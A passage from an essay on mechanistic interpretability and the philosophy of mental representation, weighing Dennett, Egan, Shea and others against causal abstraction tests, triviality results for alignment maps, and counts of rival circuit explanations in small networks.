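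Daniel Dennett argued more generally that someone could predict a system's every movement and still miss such regularities. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains Dennett's idea of a stance, which is a strategy for predicting a system. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the system will do its job (the design stance), or work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation and predict that it will act rationally (the intentional stance). Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares. If they do not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that is really there.

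In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected the reality of a pattern with compression. A pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, and the description may have exceptions. Suppose a log records whether the mushroom model warned on each of 10,000 prompts, which takes 10,000 bits to list. If the rule "it warns when the species is poisonous" is right 98 per cent of the time, specifying its 200 exceptions takes

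$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{200} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ bits},$$

plus the length of the rule itself. A rule about strings could compete only if its list of phrases was short. However, the saving depends on knowledge that the calculation leaves out, because nobody can recover the log from the short description without knowing which species are poisonous. The pattern is in the model's behaviour, but only someone who has that knowledge and reads the prompts as being about mushrooms can see it.

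Frankish makes a similar point about a model trained on a language that the observer does not know. The observer can predict that the model will give suitable answers, but not what the answers will be. Dennett also warned against attributing more specific contents than the predictions require. A thermostat cannot distinguish rooms and boilers from other things, so on his view it believes at most that something is too something. Likewise, if the mushroom model gives the same warning about deadly species and merely indigestible ones, "poisonous" is too specific and "bad to eat" is enough.

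Dennett's patterns are in the behaviour of the whole system, and finding one does not commit anybody to a view about its internal states. The log could contain a perfect pattern of warnings against poison even if component 4,117 represented something else. Dennett's account therefore lets people explain the model's behaviour in terms of content without looking inside it, but it does not help an engineer decide which component to connect to an alarm.

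### Content as a gloss on a computation

Content descriptions might help people to find regularities without doing any of the explaining. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), defends this position using David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr described a filter in the visual system that takes in the light intensity $I$ at each point of the retinal image and computes

$$F(x,y) = \nabla^2\,(G * I)(x,y).$$

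Here $G * I$ is the image after blurring with a bell-shaped weighting $G$, and $\nabla^2$ sums the second derivatives in the two directions. The result passes through zero where the brightness changes most sharply. In ordinary surroundings, sharp changes that appear at several scales of blurring usually mark something physical, such as the boundary of an object, and vision scientists say the system represents edges.

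The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or on a planet where light behaved so differently that the result was no help in finding edges. For Egan, the explanation of how an animal sees consists of the function, the algorithm and structures that carry it out, and facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in brightness tend to coincide with edges. In her view, "it represents edges" is a gloss that connects the theory with what people wanted to understand, which is how animals see what is where. The gloss also lets a theorist classify the filter's operations as accurate or mistaken. When a shadow in dim light produces the response that normally goes with an edge, the animal makes a mistake about its surroundings, but the filter has still computed its function correctly.

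Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, states the position as three claims: no special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about, the same state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content for some practical purpose. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, calls this an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan's standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. The same state in the frog's visual system correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist may say that the state represents flies to explain the frog's place in its environment, food to explain how the frog survives, and small dark moving things to explain how the mechanism works. Egan thinks it is futile to look for a single correct answer.

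She also imagines a textbook for readers on both Earth and Twin Earth, where the same visual mechanism tracks edges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth. The textbook says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a term covering both, and readers complain that they need an appendix to find out how anyone sees. A manual for the two networks with the same weights could have the same problem. It could label component 4,117 "to be avoided", which fits both poisonous mushrooms and fraudulent bonds, but a cook would still need a separate explanation of how the network identifies poisonous mushrooms.

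Language models sometimes come close to Egan's examples. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models name the capital of a country. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to their activations and then answered "Warsaw" instead of "Poland". When the researchers added that vector on prompts about other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it often raised the city's rank without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. In Egan's terms, vector addition is the function computed, and "finding the capital" is the gloss.

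Nobody has an equivalent description of how the mushroom model gets from a species to a warning. The model's weights completely specify a function, but Egan's functions are explanatory because scientists already understand them, and nobody understands a list of billions of weights. Her position would gain support if researchers found a compact mathematical description of how the model reaches the warning, and if that description, combined with facts about mushrooms and mushroom guides, predicted the model's errors as well as "it represents poison" does. It would lose support if sorting states by their mathematics repeatedly put together states that behave differently, and sorting them by content did not.

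Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts two conditions that he finds in Egan's argument and claims that some research meets them. Content belongs in an explanation only if scientists distinguish states partly by their content, so that changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it, and only if a natural relation, rather than the theorist's convenience, determines that content. Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions, because what the system can discriminate and decode limits what its states can represent. On this standard, whether component 4,117 represents poison depends partly on whether later parts of the network distinguish poisonous species from bitter ones. But no part of either network can distinguish poison from fraud, so this reply does not show that the difference between the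 archives matters to the explanation.

Two other criticisms of Egan apply to interpretability. A reader of her précis objected that theorists describe the capacity they want to explain in terms of content, so content is there from the beginning. Egan replied that an explanation does not have to use the same terms as the description of what it explains. That seems right, but a researcher who wants to explain why the model warned about poison, and not just why certain characters appeared on the screen, still needs some way to connect the mathematics with poison. The other criticism is that Egan is a realist about vehicles but a pragmatist about content, views that Mace and Roskies call uneasy bedfellows in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. Neural networks give good reason for unease, because component 4,117 exists only relative to an autoencoder whose size a researcher chose. If dependence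 on a theorist's choices excludes "poisonous" from the theory, it may exclude the component as well.

### Detectors, relays and representations

Egan asks what calling a state a representation does for the theorist. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asked what a state must do for a system in order to count as a representation, and called this the job description challenge. The movement of a gun's firing pin, for example, depends reliably on the trigger and has a definite effect, which is to strike the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the trigger as having moved adds nothing to saying that the pin passes on the force.

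Ramsey thought that many of the states neuroscientists call representations are like the firing pin in a gun. They respond to some condition and cause something else, so "detector" or "relay" describes them fully. He thought maps and models have a better claim to be called representations, because a system can use the relations between their parts in place of the relations between the things they stand for. For example, a walker can compare two routes on a map to find out which is shorter before taking either.

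Component 4,117 could satisfy claims 1 to 3 and still be a relay that activates on death caps and produces warnings. To meet Ramsey's challenge, a researcher would look for a set of states whose relations to one another the model uses. For example, the activations for different species might lie along a line from harmless to deadly. Moving one species' activation along that line should then change the answer to "Which of these two is worse for a child?" in the right direction, as well as what the model writes about doses and symptoms. If the component only switched prohibitions on, calling it a relay would be enough.

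### Explaining success and failure

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea allowed that even a detector can represent, provided that the system exploits its relation to the world. He took the main job of content to be explaining why behaviour succeeds or fails. As Bernache Maldonado sets out the theory, it has the following conditions:

1. The system has a task function, an outcome that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback and contributing to an organism's survival can all stabilise an outcome.
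2. Some of its internal states stand in an exploitable relation to features of the world that matter to the outcome.
3. The processing of those states amounts to an algorithm for producing the outcome.

One exploitable relation is correlation. State $F$ of a component $a$ carries information about condition $G$ of a thing $b$ if and only if

$$P(Gb \mid Fa) \neq P(Gb).$$

The other is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states mirror relations between things in the world. If $V$ is a relation between states $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and $H$ is a relation between things in the world, there must be a mapping $f$ from the states to the things such that, for every pair,

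$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H\big(f(v_i), f(v_j)\big).$$

Neither relation determines content by itself. Suppose one in ten of the species users describe is poisonous, but nine in ten are when component 4,117 is active. The component then carries information about which species are poisonous, but also about which are unsafe to eat and which ones authors warn against. To choose among these, Shea looked for the correlation that most directly explains how the system performs its task. If the task is to keep users from harm, the correlation with poison explains success directly, while the correlation with authors' warnings helps only because authors tend to warn against poisonous species.

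On Shea's account, content explains why a model's output succeeds or fails, rather than why the model produced it. The same activations would have produced the words "do not eat it" whether or not the mushroom was poisonous, but explaining why the words were good advice requires mentioning the mushroom. When the component becomes active on a harmless species, the needless warning is a failure due to misrepresentation. Evidence would favour this account if the model's bad advice was concentrated on species where the component's activity doesn't match whether the species is poisonous. It would count against the account if the advice stayed just as good after researchers had destroyed the component's correlation with poison.

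Egan objected in 2020 that the correlations already explain success and that the word "representation" only draws attention to them. Shea replied that without representation it is hard to understand why some of a system's robust outcomes count as successes and others do not. Egan and Shea could agree about the result of every experiment on the mushroom model, since Egan's explanation also includes the correlation with poison.

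Bernache Maldonado grants Shea that the representations are real, but objects that their content arises too late to explain how a state got its role, so it is as idle as on other theories that derive content from a state's effects. Replying that content arises as soon as the algorithm is in place would not help, because the physical process is already at work by then.

Robert Cummins and colleagues argued in 2006 that content must exist before it is used, because learning consists in coming to exploit what states already represent. They asked why anyone would count a network's early responses as errors if content arose only at the end of learning. On their view, if a component of the mushroom model tracked poison before it began to promote warnings, it already had its content. Bernache Maldonado disagrees, because counting a response as an error requires a standard for the task, which people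 can have without attributing content to anything inside the network.

His argument seems to refute the idea that content, as Shea defines it, explains how a component got its role, but not the idea that content helps explain the component's later successes. Shells, for example, become money because people accept them as payment, and the fact that they are money then helps explain why a trader accepts them the next day. Bernache Maldonado could answer that the habit of accepting shells explains both facts. But the same objection applies to Fodor's economist, who has good reason to keep using the word "money".

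Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) tried to show with interventions that structural correspondence itself matters to success. If someone changes the structure of a rat's internal map, the rat runs differently and gets lost. If someone then rebuilds the maze to match the altered map, the rat succeeds again, although it still runs differently. The rat's success therefore depended on the fit between map and maze. Bernache Maldonado replies that components which represent nothing can pass this test. Suppose one component of the mushroom model controls the length of its answers, and a website cuts off long messages. Strengthening the component makes the advice useless, and raising the website's limit makes it useful again, but the component does not represent the limit. So the test cannot identify representations unless researchers also show that training gave the component its role because of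 the correspondence.

### Texas, the word "Texas" or a pattern of use

In the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which contributed to the answer "Austin". The "Texas" features might represent the place, the word, or a pattern of use in which "Dallas", "Houston" and "Austin" occur together. The prompt mentions Dallas but not Texas, so the features do not simply detect the word "Texas" in the input, though they might still represent that the word would fit there. A feature that stayed active for "the Lone Star State" and for Spanish text about Tejas would be unlikely to represent a particular word, but it could still represent either the place or the pattern of use.

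Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors in a language model could be about anything outside language. They base the question on a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds every symbol defined only by other symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about. They hold that having a body or processing images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and that some models trained only on text can have it. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the 2026 version of their argument requires that internal states carry information about the world, which they can do through text. It also requires that a history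 of selection has given those states the function of carrying that information.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's inputs are more than strings, because they have a history of people using them to refer to things. If that is right, "Texas" in a model's answer can refer to Texas, just as "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon when spoken by someone who never met him. "Poisonous" would also mean poisonous in the output of one network in the previous section and fraudulent in the output of the other. But a word in the output could refer to Texas even if no feature inside the model did. Rhee points out that a history of use does not explain what kind of internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide the model's behaviour.

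Iwan Williams looks for the connection in structural correspondence. In one study he discusses, prompts about similar colours produced similar activations. In another, researchers could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations. He warns against concluding that the models represent colours or places. The way people use colour words also mirrors the relations between colours, so a model that had learned only the statistics of the words would show the same correspondence.

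He therefore asks whether later processing depends on the internal relation, and whether the system's success depends on how well that relation matches the world. The experiment with capitals is some evidence that later processing depends on the internal relation. Measuring success requires knowing the model's task. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict the next word.

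Williams identifies a model's task from its training, as Shea does from learning. Pre-training on text prediction rewards the probable word even when it makes a statement false. Later training on human ratings penalises answers because they are false or unhelpful, so it can give a model the task of getting things right. Williams adds that a model with pre-training alone might still represent real places as a step towards predicting what people will write about them.

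His proposed experiment alters the arrangement of a model's activations, first to match the facts more closely and then to match the statistics of words. Facts and word statistics differ in cases like Australia, whose name may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra, the capital. Whichever change improves performance more, measured by the training objective, indicates which correspondence the model uses. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models became much worse at naming the country. However, they did not try the corresponding change for word statistics, and they scored answers by the facts, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

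A researcher could rearrange the mushroom model's activations for many species to match their measured toxicity, and then to match how often writers warn against them. If toxicity turned out to matter more in a model trained on human ratings, that would be good evidence that its states represent poison and not just a way of writing about mushrooms.

Raters complicate the argument from training because they approve of answers that agree with what they have read. If every guide wrongly called a deadly species edible, raters would reward the model for recommending it. Over the whole of training, poison still helps to explain their approval, since the guides describe species that made people ill. But the species' reputation explains it more directly, so Shea's preference for the most direct explanation would favour "reputed to be poisonous" as the content of component 4,117. To make poison itself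 the better candidate, developers would need feedback that depends on whether people fell ill.

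## A formal test of when a higher-level description is true of a network

On Shea's account, internal states represent something only if their processing amounts to an algorithm for producing the right outcome. Egan treats content as a gloss, but she also needs to know which function a system computes. Both positions therefore depend on establishing that billions of multiplications amount to one algorithm rather than another. Causal abstraction is the most exact account of what this takes. It is a formal relation that holds when interventions on a network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on a simpler algorithm. The algorithm's variables can have names such as "sum of the first two numbers" or "poisonous", so testing for the relation also tests a content description.

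### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network reads three numbers and outputs their sum. It might add the first two and then the third, or it might add the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the same answers, so checking the network's answers cannot show which one it uses. One researcher proposes that a certain internal state holds the sum of the first two numbers (hypothesis A), and another proposes that the same state holds the sum of the last two (hypothesis B).

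An interchange intervention can decide between them. The researchers run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the state. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), overwrite the state with the recorded activations, and let the rest of the network carry on as usual. If hypothesis A is right, the state now holds 4 + 5 = 9, to which the network adds the third number of the base input. If hypothesis B is right, the state holds 5 + 7 = 12, to which the network adds the first number of the base input. Other hypotheses make predictions too:

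| What the state holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers (A) | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers (B) | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| First number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Second number only | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| Third number only | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| Total of all three | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

If the network prints 9, the researchers need another pair of inputs to find out whether the state holds the first number or the second. Hypotheses A and B can also coincide, which happens whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount from base to source. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network prints what the algorithm predicts. In a slightly simplified version of the definition that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All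 at Once*, give, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is a base input and $s$ is a source input. $N$ is the network with the state $V$ overwritten by its value on the source, and $H$ is the algorithm with the variable $S$ overwritten by its value on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

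A score means little unless we know what a false hypothesis would score. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9 and hypothesis A is true, hypothesis B still scores 6.7 per cent by coincidence. On a task with only two possible answers, a false hypothesis can score about 50 per cent.

### From neurons to variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the relation behind this test in a general form. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, sets of variables in which each variable takes its value from others by a fixed rule. The algorithm $H$ is then an abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

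$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Run}$ gives the final values of all the variables, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

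*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, does so by dividing the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the rest, and translating each group by itself. All the settings of a group that translate to the same value must then have the same effects, as far as the algorithm describes them. Total cholesterol, for example, fails this requirement because the same total can have different effects on heart disease.

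Trained networks seldom keep their variables in separate groups of neurons. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three numbers, and suppose that the adding network gets the total by adding two neurons, one holding $a+b-c$ and the other $2c$. The neurons hold 0 and 6 on the base input, and 2 and 14 on the source input. Swapping only the first neuron gives 2 + 6 = 8, and swapping only the second gives 0 + 14 = 14. Neither swap gives the 12 that hypothesis A predicts, because $a+b$ is spread across both neurons, as the first plus half the second. Rewritten as $(a+b,\ c)$, the base state is (3, 3) and the source state is (9, 7). The researchers swap the first entry to get (9, 3) and convert this back into neurons holding 6 and 6, and the network outputs 12.

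An alignment map rewrites each layer's activations as a new list of the same length, in which separate entries correspond to the algorithm's variables. The map must be invertible so that researchers can turn the list back into activations after altering it. They usually find the map by distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust it until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Because the search adjusts the map to make the hypothesis true, researchers have to score the result on pairs that the search did not use.

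Geiger, Icard and three co-authors tested this in 2024 on a task from animal psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the network must judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but succeeded once they allowed a rotation of the space of activations. A direction in that space then holds the result for each pair, and no single neuron corresponds to it.

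### How much content the test can establish

Interchange interventions can distinguish between two accounts of component 4,117 that switching it off did not. Suppose the algorithm has one variable for whether the species is poisonous and another for what the user wants, and uses both to determine the answer. In the source conversation, a novelist wants a mushroom for a murder plot, and the model recommends the death cap. In the base conversation, a cook asks about chanterelles, and the model approves. If the component represents the species as poisonous, it is active in the novelist's conversation, and copying its value into the cook's conversation should make the model warn about chanterelles. If it is a switch for prohibitions, it is off in both conversations, so the model should still approve after the copy.

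The test also bears on Yablo's demand that a cause be just specific enough. It requires every pattern of activations that translates as "poisonous" to have the same effect on the answer, so the effect cannot depend on details of the activations that the translation leaves out.

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content and argue that a state between them gets its content from its place in the algorithm. They imagine a three-year-old who sees two shapes and two faces and judges whether the two relations match. If she is using the natural algorithm, some state in her brain has a content like "those two faces have the same expression", because that is the variable it realises. The state meets Harding's three criteria, including the possibility of misrepresentation. If someone forced it to "different" while both faces were smiling, her answer would be wrong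 in the same way as if she had misjudged the faces.

This makes what the internal states represent depend on what the inputs and outputs represent. The mushroom network and the bond traders' network have the same weights, so every interchange intervention gives the same result in both. Whether the variable they share is "poisonous" or "fraudulent" depends on what their words mean, which causal abstraction takes as given. Bernache Maldonado's objection to Shea, that such content arises too late to explain a state's role, also applies here. Passing the test does show that a regularity stated in terms of such contents holds when researchers intervene on the network, not only when it runs normally.

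Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the bolder claim that networks contain explanations which researchers can extract. Someone who treats a model as an oracle can trust its answer only for outside reasons, such as its record of being right, whereas on their Explanatory View the reason for the answer is in the model's internal mechanisms. They argue that because the world has regularities and training data inherit them, a model that generalises well to unseen cases must have learned some of this structure. They call the idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned structure its ur-explanation. They argue that each model has only one, and they regard finding it as the aim of interpretability.

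They also distinguish two standards that researchers often treat as one. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. For the adding network, hypotheses A and B are equally faithful to the behaviour, but at most one seems to describe the network's intermediate steps.

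However, researchers have to translate a step such as "the sum is 9" into activations before they can compare it with what the network does. Explanatory faithfulness therefore depends on which translations, or alignment maps, they may use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, in which case the ur-explanation would be uninteresting. Their view would face a more serious problem if a single network supported any explanation a researcher proposed.

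### Any algorithm in any network

Another adding network could copy the three numbers into its middle layer and add them all at once in its last step, so that it never computes the sum of just two. To test hypothesis A, a researcher rewrites the first two numbers as their sum and their difference, which are 3 and −1 for the base input. The researcher replaces the 3 with the source's sum, 9, and converts back to get 4 and 5. The network adds these to the base's third number, 3, and outputs 12. To test hypothesis B, the researcher likewise rewrites the last two numbers, swaps in the source's sum, 12, and converts back to get 5.5 and 6.5. The network then outputs 1 + 12 = 13. Each hypothesis, tested with its own map, scores 100 per cent on every pair of inputs, even though the two-number sums are computed only by the maps.

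Hypothesis B would fail in the earlier network, whose neurons held $a+b-c$ and $2c$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) put that network in the same state, but their last two numbers sum to 5 and 4 respectively, so no map from the state could recover the sum. Causal abstraction can therefore rule out an algorithm when the network's state lacks information the algorithm requires.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such losses the problem is general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

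- The possible inputs form a countable set, as the set of all finite texts does.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the condition about distinct activations. The theorem concerns interventions with values that other inputs could produce, the kind researchers normally use.

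The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because the activations still identify the input, a map can encode the value of the algorithm's variable in one entry and everything else in the spare entries. After a swap, the inverse of the map can give activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm would give after the same swap. Building the map requires complete knowledge of both the input and the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting.

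The philosophers Putnam and Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a loose notion of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if the causal relations among its parts mirror those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger argument for triviality, because the problem arises even when Chalmers's causal requirement is met.

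Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They compared three families of maps: one that only groups neurons, one that allows rotations and other distance-preserving linear changes, and one that uses an invertible neural network and can be highly non-linear. Their first networks had three layers of 16 neurons and judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, with over 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the results for the pairs are easiest to find early on. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared and the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map scored over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

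They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public training records. Given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on it from the start. The untrained models don't solve the task, so these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. On the usual reading of the score, a model with random weights would be representing the order of the names.

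The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to evaluate a logical formula with two equivalent forms:

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r).$$

Here $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each true when two given vectors are equal. One algorithm computes $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, then joins them with "or". The other computes $p \vee r$, then joins it to $q$ with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. With linear maps, each network scored perfectly on its own algorithm in that layer. On the other algorithm, one network scored about 75 per cent and the other about 65. With non-linear maps, each network scored almost as well on the other algorithm as on its own.

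In practice, the maps did not always achieve what the theorem says is possible. One algorithm for comparing the pairs copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, and it stayed near 50 per cent with every family of maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their invertible network. The result is somewhat reassuring, but only for researchers whose maps happen to be too weak to produce misleading matches.

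### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues found far too many explanations even without flexible maps, when they matched variables to neurons by simple cut-offs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

They first worked from circuits to algorithms. The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in a circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked from algorithms to circuits, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect results. They found 159 such places, with some for each algorithm.

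The median count rose steeply with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one perfect match by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

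Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from a similar network. The first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, and those gates disagree only when both of its inputs are 0, which never happens in that circuit. Other readings disagree about what a neuron represents. With a cut-off of −0.003, one neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, but with a cut-off of 0.321 it is on only if both inputs are 0. So a researcher who chooses the cut-off also chooses whether the neuron represents "not both" or "neither". A description with three levels, for zero, one or two inputs equal to 1, would fit the neuron better than either, but the study allowed only two levels.

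XOR also has only four inputs apart from added noise, so an explanation has very few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its activations, so it might allow far fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale has to show why. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not unique, so researchers who agree on the algorithm may still disagree on the vehicle.

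Disputes of this kind have arisen over networks that do arithmetic. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where the total starts again from zero on reaching 113. In their account, the network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating round a circle. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same kind of task can use a different procedure, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended Nanda's account to groups, a class of mathematical structures that includes addition modulo 113, and proposed that networks multiply matrices that represent the group's elements. Dashiell Stander and colleagues described a procedure in networks trained on permutations that sorts elements into subsets called cosets.

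Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, found in 2024 that both accounts of the group networks had missed some of the structure. They used their own, fuller account to prove that many of the networks must reach at least a certain accuracy, and they could not get useful guarantees from the earlier accounts alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this line of work as evidence that models learn genuine algorithms. It also shows that careful researchers with full access to a very small network can publish a convincing but partly wrong explanation of it.

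### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to the triviality result is to forbid flexible maps and allow only linear ones, as most researchers already do. Sutter and colleagues have evidence that supports this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and in the networks with a known algorithm, linear maps identified the right algorithm. There is also reason to expect linear maps to work, because a later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use whatever a weighted sum can recover.

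Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activations encodes a symbol and their magnitude encodes its position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss these variables. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. This is weak evidence that such models represent causal variables linearly, since nearly all the searches had used linear maps, and a method that assumes linearity cannot establish it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

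Linear maps can also mislead. The network that copied its three inputs satisfied both hypotheses under a map that used only sums and differences. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and by experiment, that linear maps can link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher has proposed. More expressive maps increased the risk. In one task, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, because the network might hold it in a form the map cannot capture.

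A restriction on the maps therefore helps most when researchers also report whether the allowed maps would fit a false description. To check this, they can fit the same family of maps to an untrained copy of the network, or to an algorithm they know the network does not use. If a linear map scores 95 per cent for "poisonous" in the trained mushroom model and 55 per cent in a copy with random weights, training has probably made the difference. If an invertible neural network scores 95 per cent in both, its score is not evidence about the model.

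### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues do not think that triviality is always bad. The theorem provides a method for controlling a network through concepts that people understand, such as "same shape", and on an interventionist view a causal explanation should do this. They think little more is needed to explain only one precisely specified set of inputs and outputs. But they add that the interventions may be too complicated for anyone to carry out. Another problem arises when the map has to contain the solution to the task, as it must for a network with random weights. The researcher then controls the output through the map and learns hardly anything about the network.

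They accept that more is needed when people want to predict what a system will do next. Suppose the child who compared shapes and faces now sees shapes and arrows. If she was using a general algorithm, she only has to register "up" and "down" in place of the expressions, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. If she fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented at most sameness of faces. Similarly, an alignment map fitted to one set of inputs should also work for others if it picks out a vehicle that the network uses.

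The experiments with Pythia support this. The main test used new sentences but allowed names to recur. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even the complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. So testing on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with complex maps.

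Testing a map on new examples of the same kind is not enough. In the networks with a known algorithm, non-linear maps made the rival algorithm look right even on inputs that the search had not used. New names are a stronger test, because a map cannot handle them by relying on what it has learned about particular people. For each content description, researchers need to work out which inputs a spurious map would be unlikely to cover.

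Geiger and colleagues also report a study by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables inside language models and then predicted the models' behavior on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two limits might be given the price in Turkish lira instead. The internal variables helped predict the model's answers where other methods could go wrong, because models tended to be right when they had matched the new input to the procedure they already had. Predicting behavior on altered inputs is closer to what an engineer needs than a high score on familiar ones.

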